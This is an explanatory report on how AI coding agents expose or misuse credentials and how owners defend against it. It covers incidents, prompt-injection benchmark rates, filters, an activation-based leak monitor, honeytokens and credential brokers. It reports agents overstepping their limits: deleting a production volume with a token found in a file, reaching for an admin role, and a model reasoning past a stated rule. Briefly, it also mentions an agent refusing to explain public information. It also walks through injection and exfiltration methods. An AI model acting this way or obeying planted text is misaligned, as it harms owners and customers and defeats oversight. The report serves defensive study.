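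The same post describes a case that didn't involve an exposed key. A user at Anthropic asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The classifier blocked it. Otherwise, the agent would have created a new, far too powerful credential on its own, and whoever received it might never have noticed the extra access.

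### What changes when nobody is watching

Before the PocketOS incident, Railway gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in its web dashboard, but no time to undo one made through the API. Railway had built the delay to protect against human mistakes and left it out of the API because programs were supposed to do only what someone had already checked. The agent used the API. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. The figure comes from Railway's blog, and a reply on its forum gives the same period.

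Without such a delay, a supervisor has to act before the request goes out. If Crane had been watching the screen, he would have had to read the command, realise that the string of letters and digits in it identified a production volume, and stop the agent in the moment before it ran. Even if the deletion could be interrupted, nine seconds would hardly have been enough. An approval prompt creates a pause, but in an Anthropic test, 1,053 paid testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands put in front of them.

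Speed also lets an agent destroy more before anyone reacts. In another case that Anthropic's classifier caught, an agent in a long session tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. A person working by hand would probably have paused after the first few, perhaps because a colleague complained.

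Abdelwahab argues that agents also lack the instinct to recover from a mistake. A person who notices one stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may make matters worse. He offers no data for this, and he overstates the contrast, since people also try to repair their mistakes quietly. But nobody is watching an unattended agent, so the owner learns of a mistake from the agent's own report, which may be wrong, or from customers.

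Whether an action can be undone often depends on arrangements that neither the agent nor its user knows about. PocketOS got its data back because Railway held copies elsewhere. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that a developer recovered only part of the data from backups after Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one in July 2026. This newer model made the kind of mistake that the PocketOS agent described in its confession, so owners can't just wait for better models to remove the problem.

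### Were these ordinary permission errors?

Amazon says that a misconfigured role caused the outage and that AI tools were involved by coincidence. Many people explain the other cases in a similar way. After the PocketOS deletion, sungkhum asked on Railway's forum whether the company would change its systems (*Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*). Another user answered that customers who don't leave a production key "in a random file like this guy did" should be fine.

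Much of this is right. Anyone who held Crane's token could have deleted the volume, including a new employee testing commands or a clean-up script with the wrong identifier. Railway's API accepted a valid token and carried out the request, so the agent didn't break any protection there. The remedies also support the argument. Amazon introduced peer review for production access, Railway delayed its deletions and Replit separated its databases. These changes would also have protected the companies from a careless person, and none depends on understanding how a language model works.

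The objection fits the AWS and Replit cases best, because both agents used access that somebody had given them. Even in those cases, it leaves out the fact that a reviewer can read a script before it runs, whereas Kiro, according to the newspaper, arrived at the deletion while it was working.

The difference is larger at PocketOS. A script that met the same credential mismatch would have stopped with an error message, and the token would have stayed unused in its file, perhaps for years. The agent looked for a way around the error. The token's excessive scope was an ordinary mistake that would have done no harm until someone went looking for a key and tried it on something it was not meant for, which an agent can do as part of a normal task.

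Employees who are locked out of a system also look for another way in, for example by borrowing a colleague's password. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. But an agent that is as careful as a person on each task can still cause more accidents, because it does more tasks and searches faster. At a hypothetical company, agents carry out 10,000 tasks a year and meet an access error in one task out of 20, or 500 errors in total. If they respond to one error in 100 by looking for another key, they make five such searches a year. Fixed scripts would produce 500 error messages and no searches. An employee with the same habits who did 500 tasks a year would make one search every four years, and would have to know where to look.

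An employee usually also knows things that are missing from the files. Someone who works at a car-rental software company knows that customers depend on the production database to stay in business, and would hesitate to use a key from an unrelated folder to delete any storage. The agent has only what is in its context and what the model learned in training. If a volume's name doesn't show that it belongs to production, the agent may have no reason to stop.

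An owner reviewing an agent's permissions has to include every credential the agent could find from where it runs, and everything each of those credentials permits. Checking only the credentials someone configured is usually enough for a fixed program, but that method would have classed Crane's agent as a staging tool with no access to production. The agent actually had control of his whole Railway account from the day he saved the token, because it could reach the token.

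Expiry also matters more here than when an agent misuses the key it is working with. Crane had made the token for an earlier purpose and left it on disk, so if it had expired after an hour, it would most likely have been useless by the time the agent found it. A short lifetime would not have helped Lemkin or AWS, because the access their agents used was current.

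## Can the model be relied on to keep a secret it can see?

Owners who leave a key within an agent's reach usually try to stop the agent from revealing it. They can instruct the model to keep the key secret, choose a model trained to refuse, filter the agent's output, scan the files it writes, or monitor the model's internal activity. All of these methods fail when no signal separates a leak from ordinary work.

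### Instructions and trained refusal

An instruction such as "never reveal a password" works only if the model recognises that its next step would reveal one. An agent that opens .env to look up a variable's name has already sent any password in that file to the model's provider, even though the step does not look like a disclosure.

Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) describes Siren, a test Anthropic published in November 2026. Six Claude models did routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where material outside the permitted area would have helped them finish. Claude Mythos 5 misused such material in 25.8% of the scenarios, and the newest models did so in 0.6% to 1.6%. The models tried to go beyond the environment less often when its rules were stated explicitly. Anthropic ran the models without its products' safeguards, so these rates don't estimate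 everyday behaviour. In its documentation for managed agents, Anthropic nevertheless tells customers that the model's behaviour is not a security control.

A model can also read a rule and reason its way to an exception. The system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes an internal Anthropic session in which the model opened a web page with a tool that its instructions had ruled out for that purpose. In its reasoning, the model noted the rule and then concluded that it didn't apply. Such attempts to get around restrictions appeared in less than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored.

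During training, the developer rewards the model for declining certain requests and for ignoring instructions planted in material it reads, and the model then tends to do the same with similar text. Similarity is a weak signal for password requests, because owners often have good reasons to ask for their own passwords, and a thief's request can look the same.

*Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) reports tests by the identity-management company Okta on OpenClaw, a personal assistant that takes orders through messaging services. In one test, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 could read the passwords stored on its owner's computer, and an intruder who had taken over the owner's messaging account obtained a login token. In another, an agent disclosed a refresh token for a test email account when asked, then immediately warned that the token should be revoked. An agent running a model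 without the usual safety training leaked its entire credential store into a web form, although it had been told only to fill out the form.

Agents running Claude often recognised risky requests, and one refused to write code that would have exposed the credentials in its context. Another became so cautious that it would not explain how a token was stored, even though that information was public. Okta, which sells access controls, gives no success rates, so its tests show that such leaks can happen but not how often.

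Resisting planted text and refusing harmful requests are also separate abilities. Claude Opus 5.5 did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test Anthropic reported, according to its system card. But in the tests of Claude Code and computer-use agents, it refused malicious user requests less often than the other models compared. An owner who chooses a model for its injection results may therefore get one that is easier to misuse through direct requests.

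### The newest measured rates

The most useful comparison of models in 2026 comes from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. In its 28 scenarios, text is planted to make an agent do something harmful, such as send out private data or destroy files. The testers selected 1,130 attacks that had worked well across different models.

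The Opus 5 system card reports an attacker's chance of succeeding within a given number of attempts. Against Opus 5, the chance was 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15. Within 15 attempts, it was 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark (the most resistant model from another company), 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 43.9% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. All of these figures come from Anthropic, including those for its competitors' models.

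Companies often give repetitive work to cheaper models. One of these, Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released in October 2026, largely matched the company's leading models at resisting attacks in coding and computer-use tests where the attacker adapted to it. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), it did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, mostly in tasks where the model operates a graphical interface.

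The kind of task can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that with the older Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded in one coding environment, but on a graphical screen the attacker's chance of success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Developers also measure different things. According to VentureBeat's comparison of the companies' figures, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 gave a single robustness score, which covered known attacks on connectors to other services.

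OpenAI has also published a much lower attack success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol than Anthropic measured. OpenAI trains an automated attacker, GPT-Red, against its own models and uses the resulting attacks to train the next ones. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that Sol failed against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the attacker writes to the model itself. On Gray Swan's benchmark, which places the attack in material the agent reads, a single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, about 60 times as often. The tests differ in several ways, but the lower rate comes from an attacker that OpenAI had used to train Sol.

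Training agents on more attacks doesn't always help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a large collection of successful attacks may be the same attack repeated, and that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

### When the measured rate is zero

Anthropic also tested its browser agent against prompt injection in 129 environments, with ten attempts in each. Without safeguards, 3.7% of the attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. None succeeded when Anthropic turned on auto mode, which checks incoming text for planted instructions and blocks dangerous tool calls. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* calls this a big deal because OpenAI admitted the previous December that the problem might never be fully solved.

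The true success rate can be above zero even when a test records no successes. If n independent trials all fail, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a rate of 3/n would produce no successes only about 5% of the time. For 129 environments, that limit is 2.3%. The limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that an outside firm commissioned by Anthropic to attack Claude Code in auto mode had a success rate of 0.00% over 720 runs, but that the researcher Johann Rehberger then succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample.

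By the 3/n rule, 720 failed attacks would put the success rate below 0.42%. Rehberger's rate was over a hundred times higher. Both results can be correct because he used an attack that the firm's scenarios did not represent. An owner also has to worry about such attacks, which nobody can sample in advance. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of simulated office work from the security vendor PromptArmor, likewise claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider.

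### What a small rate means over many attempts

If each attempt to extract a key succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1%, 100 attempts give about a 63% chance. The chance of at least one success matters more to the key's owner than the chance per attempt, because a thief needs to succeed only once to copy the key.

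Real attempts are not independent. The table compares the formula with the results above for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and with an older curve for Claude Opus 4.5 reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The last row comes from Anthropic's coding test of Opus 5 without extra safeguards, in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios.

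| Model | Success per attempt | Attempts | Chance of a success if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% (13 of 40 scenarios) |

The measured chance is lower in every row because successes cluster in certain scenarios. In the coding test, about 45 of 8,000 attempts succeeded, all in 13 scenarios. None of the 200 attempts at each of the other 27 did. The average rate therefore tells an owner less than whether their set-up resembles one of the 13, which is hard to know beforehand.

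Clustering also matters when one planted text reaches many agents. If a hundred companies run the same model and their agents read the same poisoned page, the attack may fail at every company or succeed at most of them.

An attacker who adapts to the model's replies can raise the odds further. Cisco tested 15 models from five companies, first with single hostile prompts and then with conversations in which the attacker adjusted to each reply. The success rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% against GPT-5.4 and from 3.6% to 16.2% against Claude Opus 4.6, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. The rate for Amazon's Nova Micro fell from 64.9% to 30.9%, so no standard correction can convert single-prompt rates into multi-turn rates. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*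 (2026) adds that the two methods ranked the models differently.

Cisco tested models by themselves, not agents holding keys, and newer models have since replaced most of the ones it tested. An attacker who plants text in a bug report may never see how the agent responds. Anthropic points out that its automated attackers have an easier task than real ones, who usually don't know the details of the target and risk detection with each attempt.

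### Filters and scanners

An output filter looks for secrets in what the agent is about to send, by checking for values on its list or text in the usual form of a key. It can miss encoded secrets, ordinary-looking passwords, and anything that leaves through a channel it doesn't read. An input filter looks for planted instructions in what the agent is about to read. These are hard to detect because people can phrase an instruction in countless ways, and documentation is full of legitimate ones.

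In a June 2026 workshop paper, *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar tested both kinds of filter on published injection attacks. The output filter caught 55% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 8% of harmless prompts. The input filter caught 60%, with false alarms on 15%. An owner can tighten either filter to catch more attacks, but it will then usually interrupt more legitimate work.

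Secret scanners apply similar patterns to stored files and commits, so they have the same gaps, such as the passwords that Claude Code saved inside commands. A scanner can prevent a leak if it runs before a commit leaves the laptop. If it runs on the public site, it can only report the leak, perhaps after a thief has copied the secret. Neither type detects a password in a web request. Scanning is probably most useful before the agent starts, when the owner can still remove any secrets the scanner finds.

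These layers can all miss the same leak. In Microsoft's test of Claude Code's GitHub Action, the model's refusal and GitHub's redaction both failed.

### Detecting a leak before the model outputs it

A filter can only judge text the model has already generated. Chauhan and Revankar asked whether a monitor could detect the theft earlier from the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text.

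In this setting, the agent's context contains credentials and material that may be hostile. The attacker can plant text in that material and may know that monitors exist, but can't change the model or the monitors. The researchers measured activations in four small open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and their main results come from a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen.

The monitor looks at the model's activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model generates its answer. The activations at the password itself can't reveal a theft, because models of this type process text in order and later text cannot affect the activations of earlier text. If the password comes before the request, its activations are the same whether the request is harmless or not.

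It uses the last quarter of the model's layers. For each layer it compares the activations z with their average μ and spread σ over 500 harmless prompts, using in essence the distance

d = √ Σᵢ ((zᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)²

where i runs over the individual numbers. A large d means that the model is in an unusual state. A small neural network, trained on examples of both kinds, combines the layers' distances into one score. Given a random attack and a random harmless prompt, the monitor scored the attack higher 99.8% of the time, compared with 73% for a plain text search. It raised false alarms on 1.5% of harmless prompts.

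The signal is missing if an attack puts the model in a state close to normal, or if normal work differs from the 500 prompts that set the baseline. Most companies couldn't use the monitor with a rented model, because the provider doesn't give customers access to the activations. The researchers knew where the credentials were in each prompt, and they warn against expecting the same accuracy in real use.

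### Honeytokens

The second part of the prototype plants honeytokens, fake secrets that raise an alarm when they appear where they shouldn't. The researchers generated fakes that imitate real keys character by character, so that a thief couldn't easily tell them apart. If the context holds m real credentials and k fakes, and an attack extracts one at random, the chance of an alarm is

P = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

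where β is the chance that the detector misses a fake. With one real key, nine fakes and a β of 1%, P is about 89%. The formula no longer holds if anything in the context reveals which key is real, and then the chance can fall to zero.

On its own, searching the output for honeytokens caught only 30% of the attacks but raised no false alarms, since no legitimate task uses a fake key. The full system caught 94%, with false alarms on 1.8% of harmless prompts. Without access to activations, it caught 71%, with a false alarm rate of 0.8%. A third monitor, which adds up small disclosures over a conversation, caught 45 of 50 simulated slow leaks, while a commonly used guard model that checked each turn separately caught 6. The researchers call all these results preliminary, and they wrote the 50 conversations themselves.

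Even a 1.8% false-alarm rate produces many alarms in a busy company. Suppose its agents handle 10,000 prompts a day and ten of these are attacks. The system would catch nine of the attacks on average and raise about 180 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 20 would be real. Staff who investigate 190 alarms a day may start dismissing them. If the system instead blocks every suspicious prompt, it will interrupt legitimate work about 180 times a day.

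The paper excludes a malicious model provider, a compromised harness and several indirect channels. It also excludes credentials that the agent passes in tool calls, an omission the researchers call "a severe structural blind spot". For a coding agent, this leaves out most of the danger, because its commands, web requests and commits are all tool calls. The researchers propose applying the same checks to each tool call before the harness carries it out, but they haven't tested this.

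Owners can also use honeytokens without monitoring the model, by leaving a fake cloud key in a secrets file and having the cloud provider alert them when anyone tries it. Liu and colleagues caught dishonest routers this way. The alarm works whether the thief used planted text, a malicious package or a router, but it doesn't go off if the thief takes only the real key or saves the fake one for later. When it does go off, it cuts the detection time in the usable window W from weeks to perhaps minutes. Somebody still has to revoke the real key, which may come too late, since the agent that raided Key Vault needed only five minutes.

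### Lower odds do not limit the loss

These measures are worth having. Better training cut the success rate of attacks in Anthropic's coding test from 7.03% of attempts with Opus 4.8 to 0.56% with Opus 5, and checks on incoming text cut it to 0.18%. Clear instructions and filters can also stop an agent from carelessly copying a key into a comment or a commit when no attacker is involved. In IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws*, Kirk said that an attacker has to work "long and slow" to trick an agent. That slows the attacker and gives the owner more chances to notice.

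Measures that make a leak less likely don't limit the damage when one happens. If a password opens the records of a million customers, cutting the chance of a leak to a twelfth also cuts the expected loss to a twelfth, but a single leak still exposes all million records. The owner also doesn't know the true chance of a leak, because every published rate depends on which attacks the testers tried. This risk may be acceptable for a key with a low spending cap, because the cap limits the loss even if every other measure fails.

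Removing the secret from the agent's environment works even against attacks that nobody has invented yet, because, as Kirk and Daly put it, "Agents can't expose secrets they were never given." Removal can fail if the owner overlooks a copy of the key or leaves it in a process the agent can still read. But the owner can look for such copies by listing what the agent's account and tools can reach, whereas no comparable inspection of a model can establish that it will refuse every future request.

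## Can an agent do its work without holding the secret?

An agent can use most web services without holding the secret. A credential broker is a trusted service outside the sandbox that adds the credential to a permitted request, so the agent can use a key that its environment never contains. Docker, Anthropic and OpenAI all offer one, and *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (2026) describes the same arrangement in Google's Gemini API. Text planted to manipulate the agent can't extract the key from its environment, but it can still make the agent send a request, and the broker may add the key to that request.

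### One request through Docker's broker

Suppose the developer runs the coding agent in a Docker sandbox and asks it to open a pull request with the repaired migration. GitHub requires a token for this, which the developer has stored in the operating system's password store on the host, the machine that runs the sandbox. The sandbox is a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, so programs inside it can open the host's files only in folders that the developer shares.

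A web request starts with headers, labelled lines that precede its content, and the token normally goes in one of them. Docker's *Architecture* follows such a request through six steps:

1. The agent's code prepares the request with a placeholder where the token belongs.
2. The request leaves the microVM and reaches a proxy, a program on the host that forwards network traffic.
3. The proxy checks the destination against the network policy and continues only if a rule permits it.
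4. The proxy looks up the matching credential on the host.
5. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and sends the request to GitHub.
6. GitHub's answer returns through the proxy to the agent.

HTTPS encrypts web requests, so an ordinary proxy cannot edit them. Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) explains that this proxy ends the encrypted connection, reads the request, and encrypts it again with a certificate authority that the sandbox trusts. Docker's *Manage credentials* adds that the proxy forwards unencrypted HTTP requests without inserting a stored credential, which would otherwise cross the network as readable text.

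If the agent prints the variable that should hold the token, it gets only the placeholder. A practitioner writing for DZone searched a sandbox's environment for keys while the agent was making authenticated requests, and found none.

A service's response can also expose the secret to the agent. Some services repeat a request's headers in their error messages, which would put the real token into the agent's context. For one type of stored secret, which Docker still labels experimental, its proxy searches the response and masks the secret, both in its original form and in three common encodings. Docker acknowledges that the filter misses secrets that a service splits across separate fields, and that it doesn't inspect WebSocket messages, which some services use for continuous two-way traffic.

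### Why each key needs a fixed destination

If the proxy inserted the token wherever it found the placeholder, an attacker could plant text that made the agent send the placeholder to the attacker's server, and the proxy would send the token there. The owner therefore has to limit each token to approved addresses.

OpenAI's hosted sandboxes use two lists of hosts. One contains the hosts the sandbox may connect to, and the other, attached to the credential, contains the hosts that may receive the real secret. An agent can then read a documentation site without the broker sending the GitHub token there. OpenAI accepts only exact host names in the second list. Docker also permits patterns that cover every subdomain of a site, which is risky if the site gives users their own subdomains.

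It also matters where in a request the proxy replaces the placeholder. For secrets that a user had defined by hand, Docker's proxy in August 2026 replaced the placeholder anywhere in a request to an approved host. By December, it did so only in the headers configured for that secret. Docker doesn't give a reason for the change, but under the older behaviour, if planted text made the agent write the placeholder into a public comment on an approved site, the proxy would have replaced it with the real key.

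An owner can also turn the binding off. Anthropic lets customers mark a credential as "unrestricted", which leaves the network policy of the session's environment as the only limit on where the secret can go. According to the security company Pluto Security, that policy allows full internet access by default. With both settings, the broker would send the secret to any server the agent contacts.

### Why the sandbox must have no other way out

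ZenML's *Credential proxy*, a tutorial from a company that makes tools for running machine-learning software, deliberately leaves a gap of this kind. Its agent looks up facts in a private wiki through a broker, but the sandbox can also reach the wiki directly. Only the broker has the token, so a direct request fails with a "not authorised" error and the token stays safe even with this second route open.

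Keeping a key in a broker does not protect the other data and credentials an agent can reach. If no network policy blocks it, an agent that can bypass the broker can send source code or customer data to any address. It can also use any other credential it finds in the sandbox. On a rented cloud machine, it might reach the metadata service and obtain the machine's own credentials, which could allow more access than the key in the broker.

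Docker therefore sends all outgoing TCP traffic, including web requests and most other connections, through the host's proxy. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes the controls on other routes. UDP, which some programs use instead of TCP, is off by default. Docker blocks ICMP, which tools such as ping use, and looks up domain names through an internal service that also follows the policy. An attacker could otherwise hide data in the names that a program looks up.

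The shared project folder is harder to close off, because the agent needs it to deliver its work. By default, the agent and the developer edit the same files. The agent could change a Git hook, a script that Git runs automatically on events such as a commit. The next time the developer commits from outside the sandbox, the script runs under the developer's account on the host, where the real keys are. The usual list of changes doesn't show hooks. Docker offers a mode in which the agent edits a private copy and the developer fetches the results. It also recommends treating files from a shared folder like a contribution from a stranger.

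### Anthropic's two patterns

Anthropic runs agents for customers in a service called Managed Agents. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company first put the harness, the session's history, the code that the model generated and the credentials in one container. Because the credentials were there, a prompt injection "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment" to obtain them. An attacker with those credentials could start new sessions without the original session's restrictions.

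Narrower tokens would have reduced the danger, but Anthropic considered them insufficient because they depend on an assumption about what a model cannot do with limited access, and models keep getting more capable. Instead, it moved the harness out of the container. The harness now calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending a name and an input and receiving text. If a sandbox fails, the harness can replace it and continue.

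Anthropic uses two patterns to give an agent's sandbox access to outside services. The first builds the access into a resource, such as a Git repository. When a session starts, the system uses the repository's token to copy the code into the sandbox and sets up Git so that the agent can later pull and push without handling the token.

The second pattern keeps credentials in a separate store called a vault. When the model calls a tool on an MCP server, the call goes to a proxy along with a token that identifies the session. The proxy uses the token to find the credential in the vault, calls the outside service and returns the result. The harness never receives the credential. This avoids the flaw Microsoft found in Claude Code's GitHub Action, where the key was in the harness's process and a file-reading tool could expose it.

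Anthropic later extended the vault to command-line programs. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the sandbox holds a placeholder in an environment variable, and the service attaches the real key at the network boundary, much as Docker does. If the owner changes a key in the vault, running sessions use the new one from their next call. OpenAI's sandboxes keep the old value until the owner starts a new session, which matters if the owner is replacing a stolen key.

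Anthropic reports that separating the parts cut the typical wait for the model's first output by about 60%, because the model could start without waiting for a container.

### Can code in the sandbox read the repository token?

*Scaling Managed Agents* says that Anthropic wires the token "into the local git remote", the setting that tells Git where the shared copy of a project is. This wording leaves it unclear whether programs in the sandbox can read the token. The simplest method in ordinary Git is to include the token in the remote's address, which Git saves as plain text in a configuration file. If Anthropic does this, the agent would never need to handle the token, but any program in the sandbox could read it.

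Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub*, the official instructions, says that the service never returns the token in its responses and that the customer can replace it during a session, but it doesn't say whether code in the sandbox can read the token. *Managed Agents*, a technical reference that circulates in an npm package and appears to be Anthropic's own, says that the token is never in the container and that a Git proxy adds it after the request has left the sandbox. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) also places repository tokens in the separate vault. "Wired in" therefore probably means that Git in the sandbox sends its traffic to Anthropic's proxy.

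On this evidence, code in the sandbox can't read the token. But the evidence comes from a vendor's descriptions, the clearest of which is a copy of uncertain origin, and no independent test seems to be public. A customer can check by starting a session with a harmless repository and a token that grants access only to that repository, then searching Git's configuration and the sandbox's files for the token's value.

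According to Docker's documentation, in the mode that gives the agent a private copy of the repository, credentials in the original's Git configuration stay on the host. But Docker also says that the sandbox can read every file under the original repository's root, which normally includes that configuration file. If the second statement is accurate, the agent can read a token saved there, even though its own copy lacks it. Docker warns that .env is also readable in this mode. A broker protects only the keys that the owner has moved into it and removed from everywhere else.

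### Signing without revealing the key

Some credentials never need to be sent to the service that checks them. When a user logs in to a server over SSH, the user's computer uses the private key to sign data tied to that connection, and the server checks the signature against the matching public key. Someone who copies the signature can't use it for another login.

An SSH agent (unrelated to AI agents) is a program that holds private keys and signs data for other programs on request. Docker connects the sandbox to the host's SSH agent by default, although kits (packages that add an agent or tools to the sandbox) written in the newest format must request the connection. When the coding agent pushes code over SSH, Git sends the data to be signed out of the sandbox, the SSH agent signs it on the host, and the signature comes back. No program in the sandbox can read the private key.

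However, any of those programs can request a signature. A malicious package installed by the coding agent could log in to every server that accepts the developer's key, if the network policy permits the connection. Its access should end when the developer shuts down the sandbox, whereas a thief with a copied key could continue from elsewhere. But the package may need only one login to add its own key to the server, as METR's attacker did. Developers also sign commits with SSH keys, and a signature made this way shows only that something in the sandbox requested it, which is weaker evidence than many reviewers would assume.

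Code in the sandbox can't use a placeholder to sign requests. Some services, including most of Amazon's cloud, expect a signature that the client computes from a secret key and the contents of the request. OpenAI recommends keeping such a key in the customer's own application and giving the agent a tool that performs the whole operation, such as storing a file. The application can then check what it is about to sign, which an ordinary SSH agent doesn't do.

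### A test with 16 probes

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a broker from inside the sandbox. Their employer, Corvic AI, makes the broker, Corvic Security Vault.

One paper divides the exposure of a credential into five stages. First, someone introduces a secret, for example by pasting it into a prompt. Second, the system copies it into the context, logs, memory and generated code. Third, a trigger such as planted text or an ordinary model error leads to disclosure or misuse. Fourth, somebody uses the credential's permissions to read, change or delete something. Fifth, the credential keeps working outside the original session. A broker can remove the first two stages, because a secret that never enters the agent's environment can't spread through it. It does much less about the fourth, since an agent without a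 secret can still request a destructive operation that the broker will authenticate.

The researchers ran two experiments on 27 September 2026. Each gave the agent's code a single connector, a stored link to one service. The code can refer to the link by name but can't open it. One connector led to FRED, an online source of economic data, and the other to GitHub. They wrote down the expected result of each probe in advance.

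With the GitHub connector, a request to GitHub returned the details of a logged-in user, although the request contained no token when the code prepared it. The researchers found no credential in the sandbox's environment variables, and two websites that send back whatever they receive showed no token. A request to OpenAI's API failed for lack of authentication, so the broker had not attached the GitHub token to it.

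In the FRED experiment, the researchers searched more places for a key. None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables had a suspicious name or a value formatted like a known credential, and none of 12 common credential files existed. Three websites that echo what they receive showed no token, and two cloud metadata addresses did not respond within six seconds.

All 16 probes produced the expected secure result, but the FRED connector failed. The broker was configured to put the key in a header, while FRED requires it in the URL, so FRED returned a missing-key error. No secret leaked, and the researchers counted this as a functional failure, separate from the security results.

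That failure weakens half of the experiment more than the paper acknowledges. Kenney and colleagues explain that a test needs a successful authenticated request as well as failed attempts to find the key, because a sandbox with no working connection would also leak nothing. Only the GitHub experiment had such a request. In the FRED experiment, which included the only search for credential files, the broker was never shown to use a key, so the absence of that key from the sandbox is weaker evidence that the broker kept it out.

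The researchers list many things they did not test, including what happens when an approved site redirects the request to another address or when an attacker has taken over an approved site. They also did not verify how the product encrypts keys or separates one customer's keys from another's. They fairly describe the study as a functional check, not a certification.

The researchers also rated eight threats before and after adding the broker. They judged likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two, so the scores reflect their priorities rather than measured risk.

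| Threat | Score without a broker | Score with a broker |
|---|---|---|
| User pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Planted instructions | 25 | 12 |
| Key sent to the wrong site | 20 | 4 |
| Code finds a key in the sandbox | 20 | 4 |
| Connector with too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

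Kenney and colleagues say that the scores for excessive permissions and planted instructions fell the least, but their results support this only for permissions. Planted instructions fell by 13 points, while misconfiguration fell by just three. Excessive permissions and planted instructions still have the two highest scores because the broker changes who holds the key, while both threats concern what someone can do with it.

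### The confused deputy again

The compiler in Norm Hardy's 1988 story was a confused deputy, a program that someone can steer despite lacking its authority. A broker doesn't prevent this problem, because a request from the sandbox with the right placeholder and a permitted destination looks the same whether the idea came from the developer or from a web page the agent has just read.

Suppose the project folder contains a file of test data for the failing migration, which a colleague once filled with 2,000 real customer records. The developer has put the GitHub token in Docker's broker and removed every other copy. While researching the error, the agent opens a forum page where an attacker has planted instructions to share the test data in a public gist (a text snippet hosted by GitHub), and the model follows them.

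The agent's code reads the file, which it is allowed to do because the task requires the test data. It then prepares a request to create the gist, with the placeholder in the header. The network policy permits GitHub and the token may be sent there, so the proxy inserts it. The token is valid and has permission to create gists, so GitHub publishes the file under the developer's name. The attacker then only has to find the gist and download the records.

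Every component worked as designed, and the token stayed secret throughout. Docker's built-in list for GitHub tokens includes the gist site. Docker warns in a blog post that the proxy filters by domain, so it can't distinguish reading documentation or copying a project from publishing the contents of a secrets file.

The broker still limited the damage. The attacker has one file and no token, and must steer the agent again to get anything else. Without the broker, the attacker could have used the same planted text to get the token, and then used the token from any computer to copy every private project the developer can open.

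As with publication, a broker does not by itself prevent deletion. If Crane had kept his Railway token in a broker, the PocketOS agent could not have found it in a file. But if he had also connected that broker to the agent's sandbox, the broker would have attached the token to the agent's request to delete the volume, and the request would have gone through.

Stricter rules in the broker can help. In ZenML's example, the broker adds the token to any request to the wiki, whatever the page and whether the request reads or writes. ZenML suggests limiting the permitted paths and methods (a web request's method specifies whether to fetch, create, change or delete something). A rule that permits only pull requests in one repository and nothing else on GitHub would have blocked the gist. But the attacker might then have the agent put the records in the pull request, where anyone can read them if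 the repository is public.

An owner can go further and replace general web access with a few specific tools. In one of OpenAI's examples, the agent can use a GitHub connection only to search and read issues, even if the token behind it permits more. Each new kind of task then requires a new tool, so this suits agents with repetitive jobs better than coding agents, whose next steps are hard to predict. A narrower token would also limit the damage, as would requiring a person's approval before the agent publishes or deletes anything.

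### Databases and other protocols

The brokers described so far are poorly suited to the production password in the migration example. Docker's proxy inserts credentials only into HTTP-based traffic and passes other connections through unchanged if the policy permits them. A program that connects to PostgreSQL uses the database's own protocol, so it needs the real password.

A broker can't swap the placeholder for the real password during a PostgreSQL login, because PostgreSQL's current default method doesn't send the password. Instead, the server sends a challenge, and the client uses the password to calculate a reply. A client with only a placeholder would calculate the wrong reply, so the broker would have to handle the whole login for it. Some database proxies do this, but the owner has to set one up for each kind of database.

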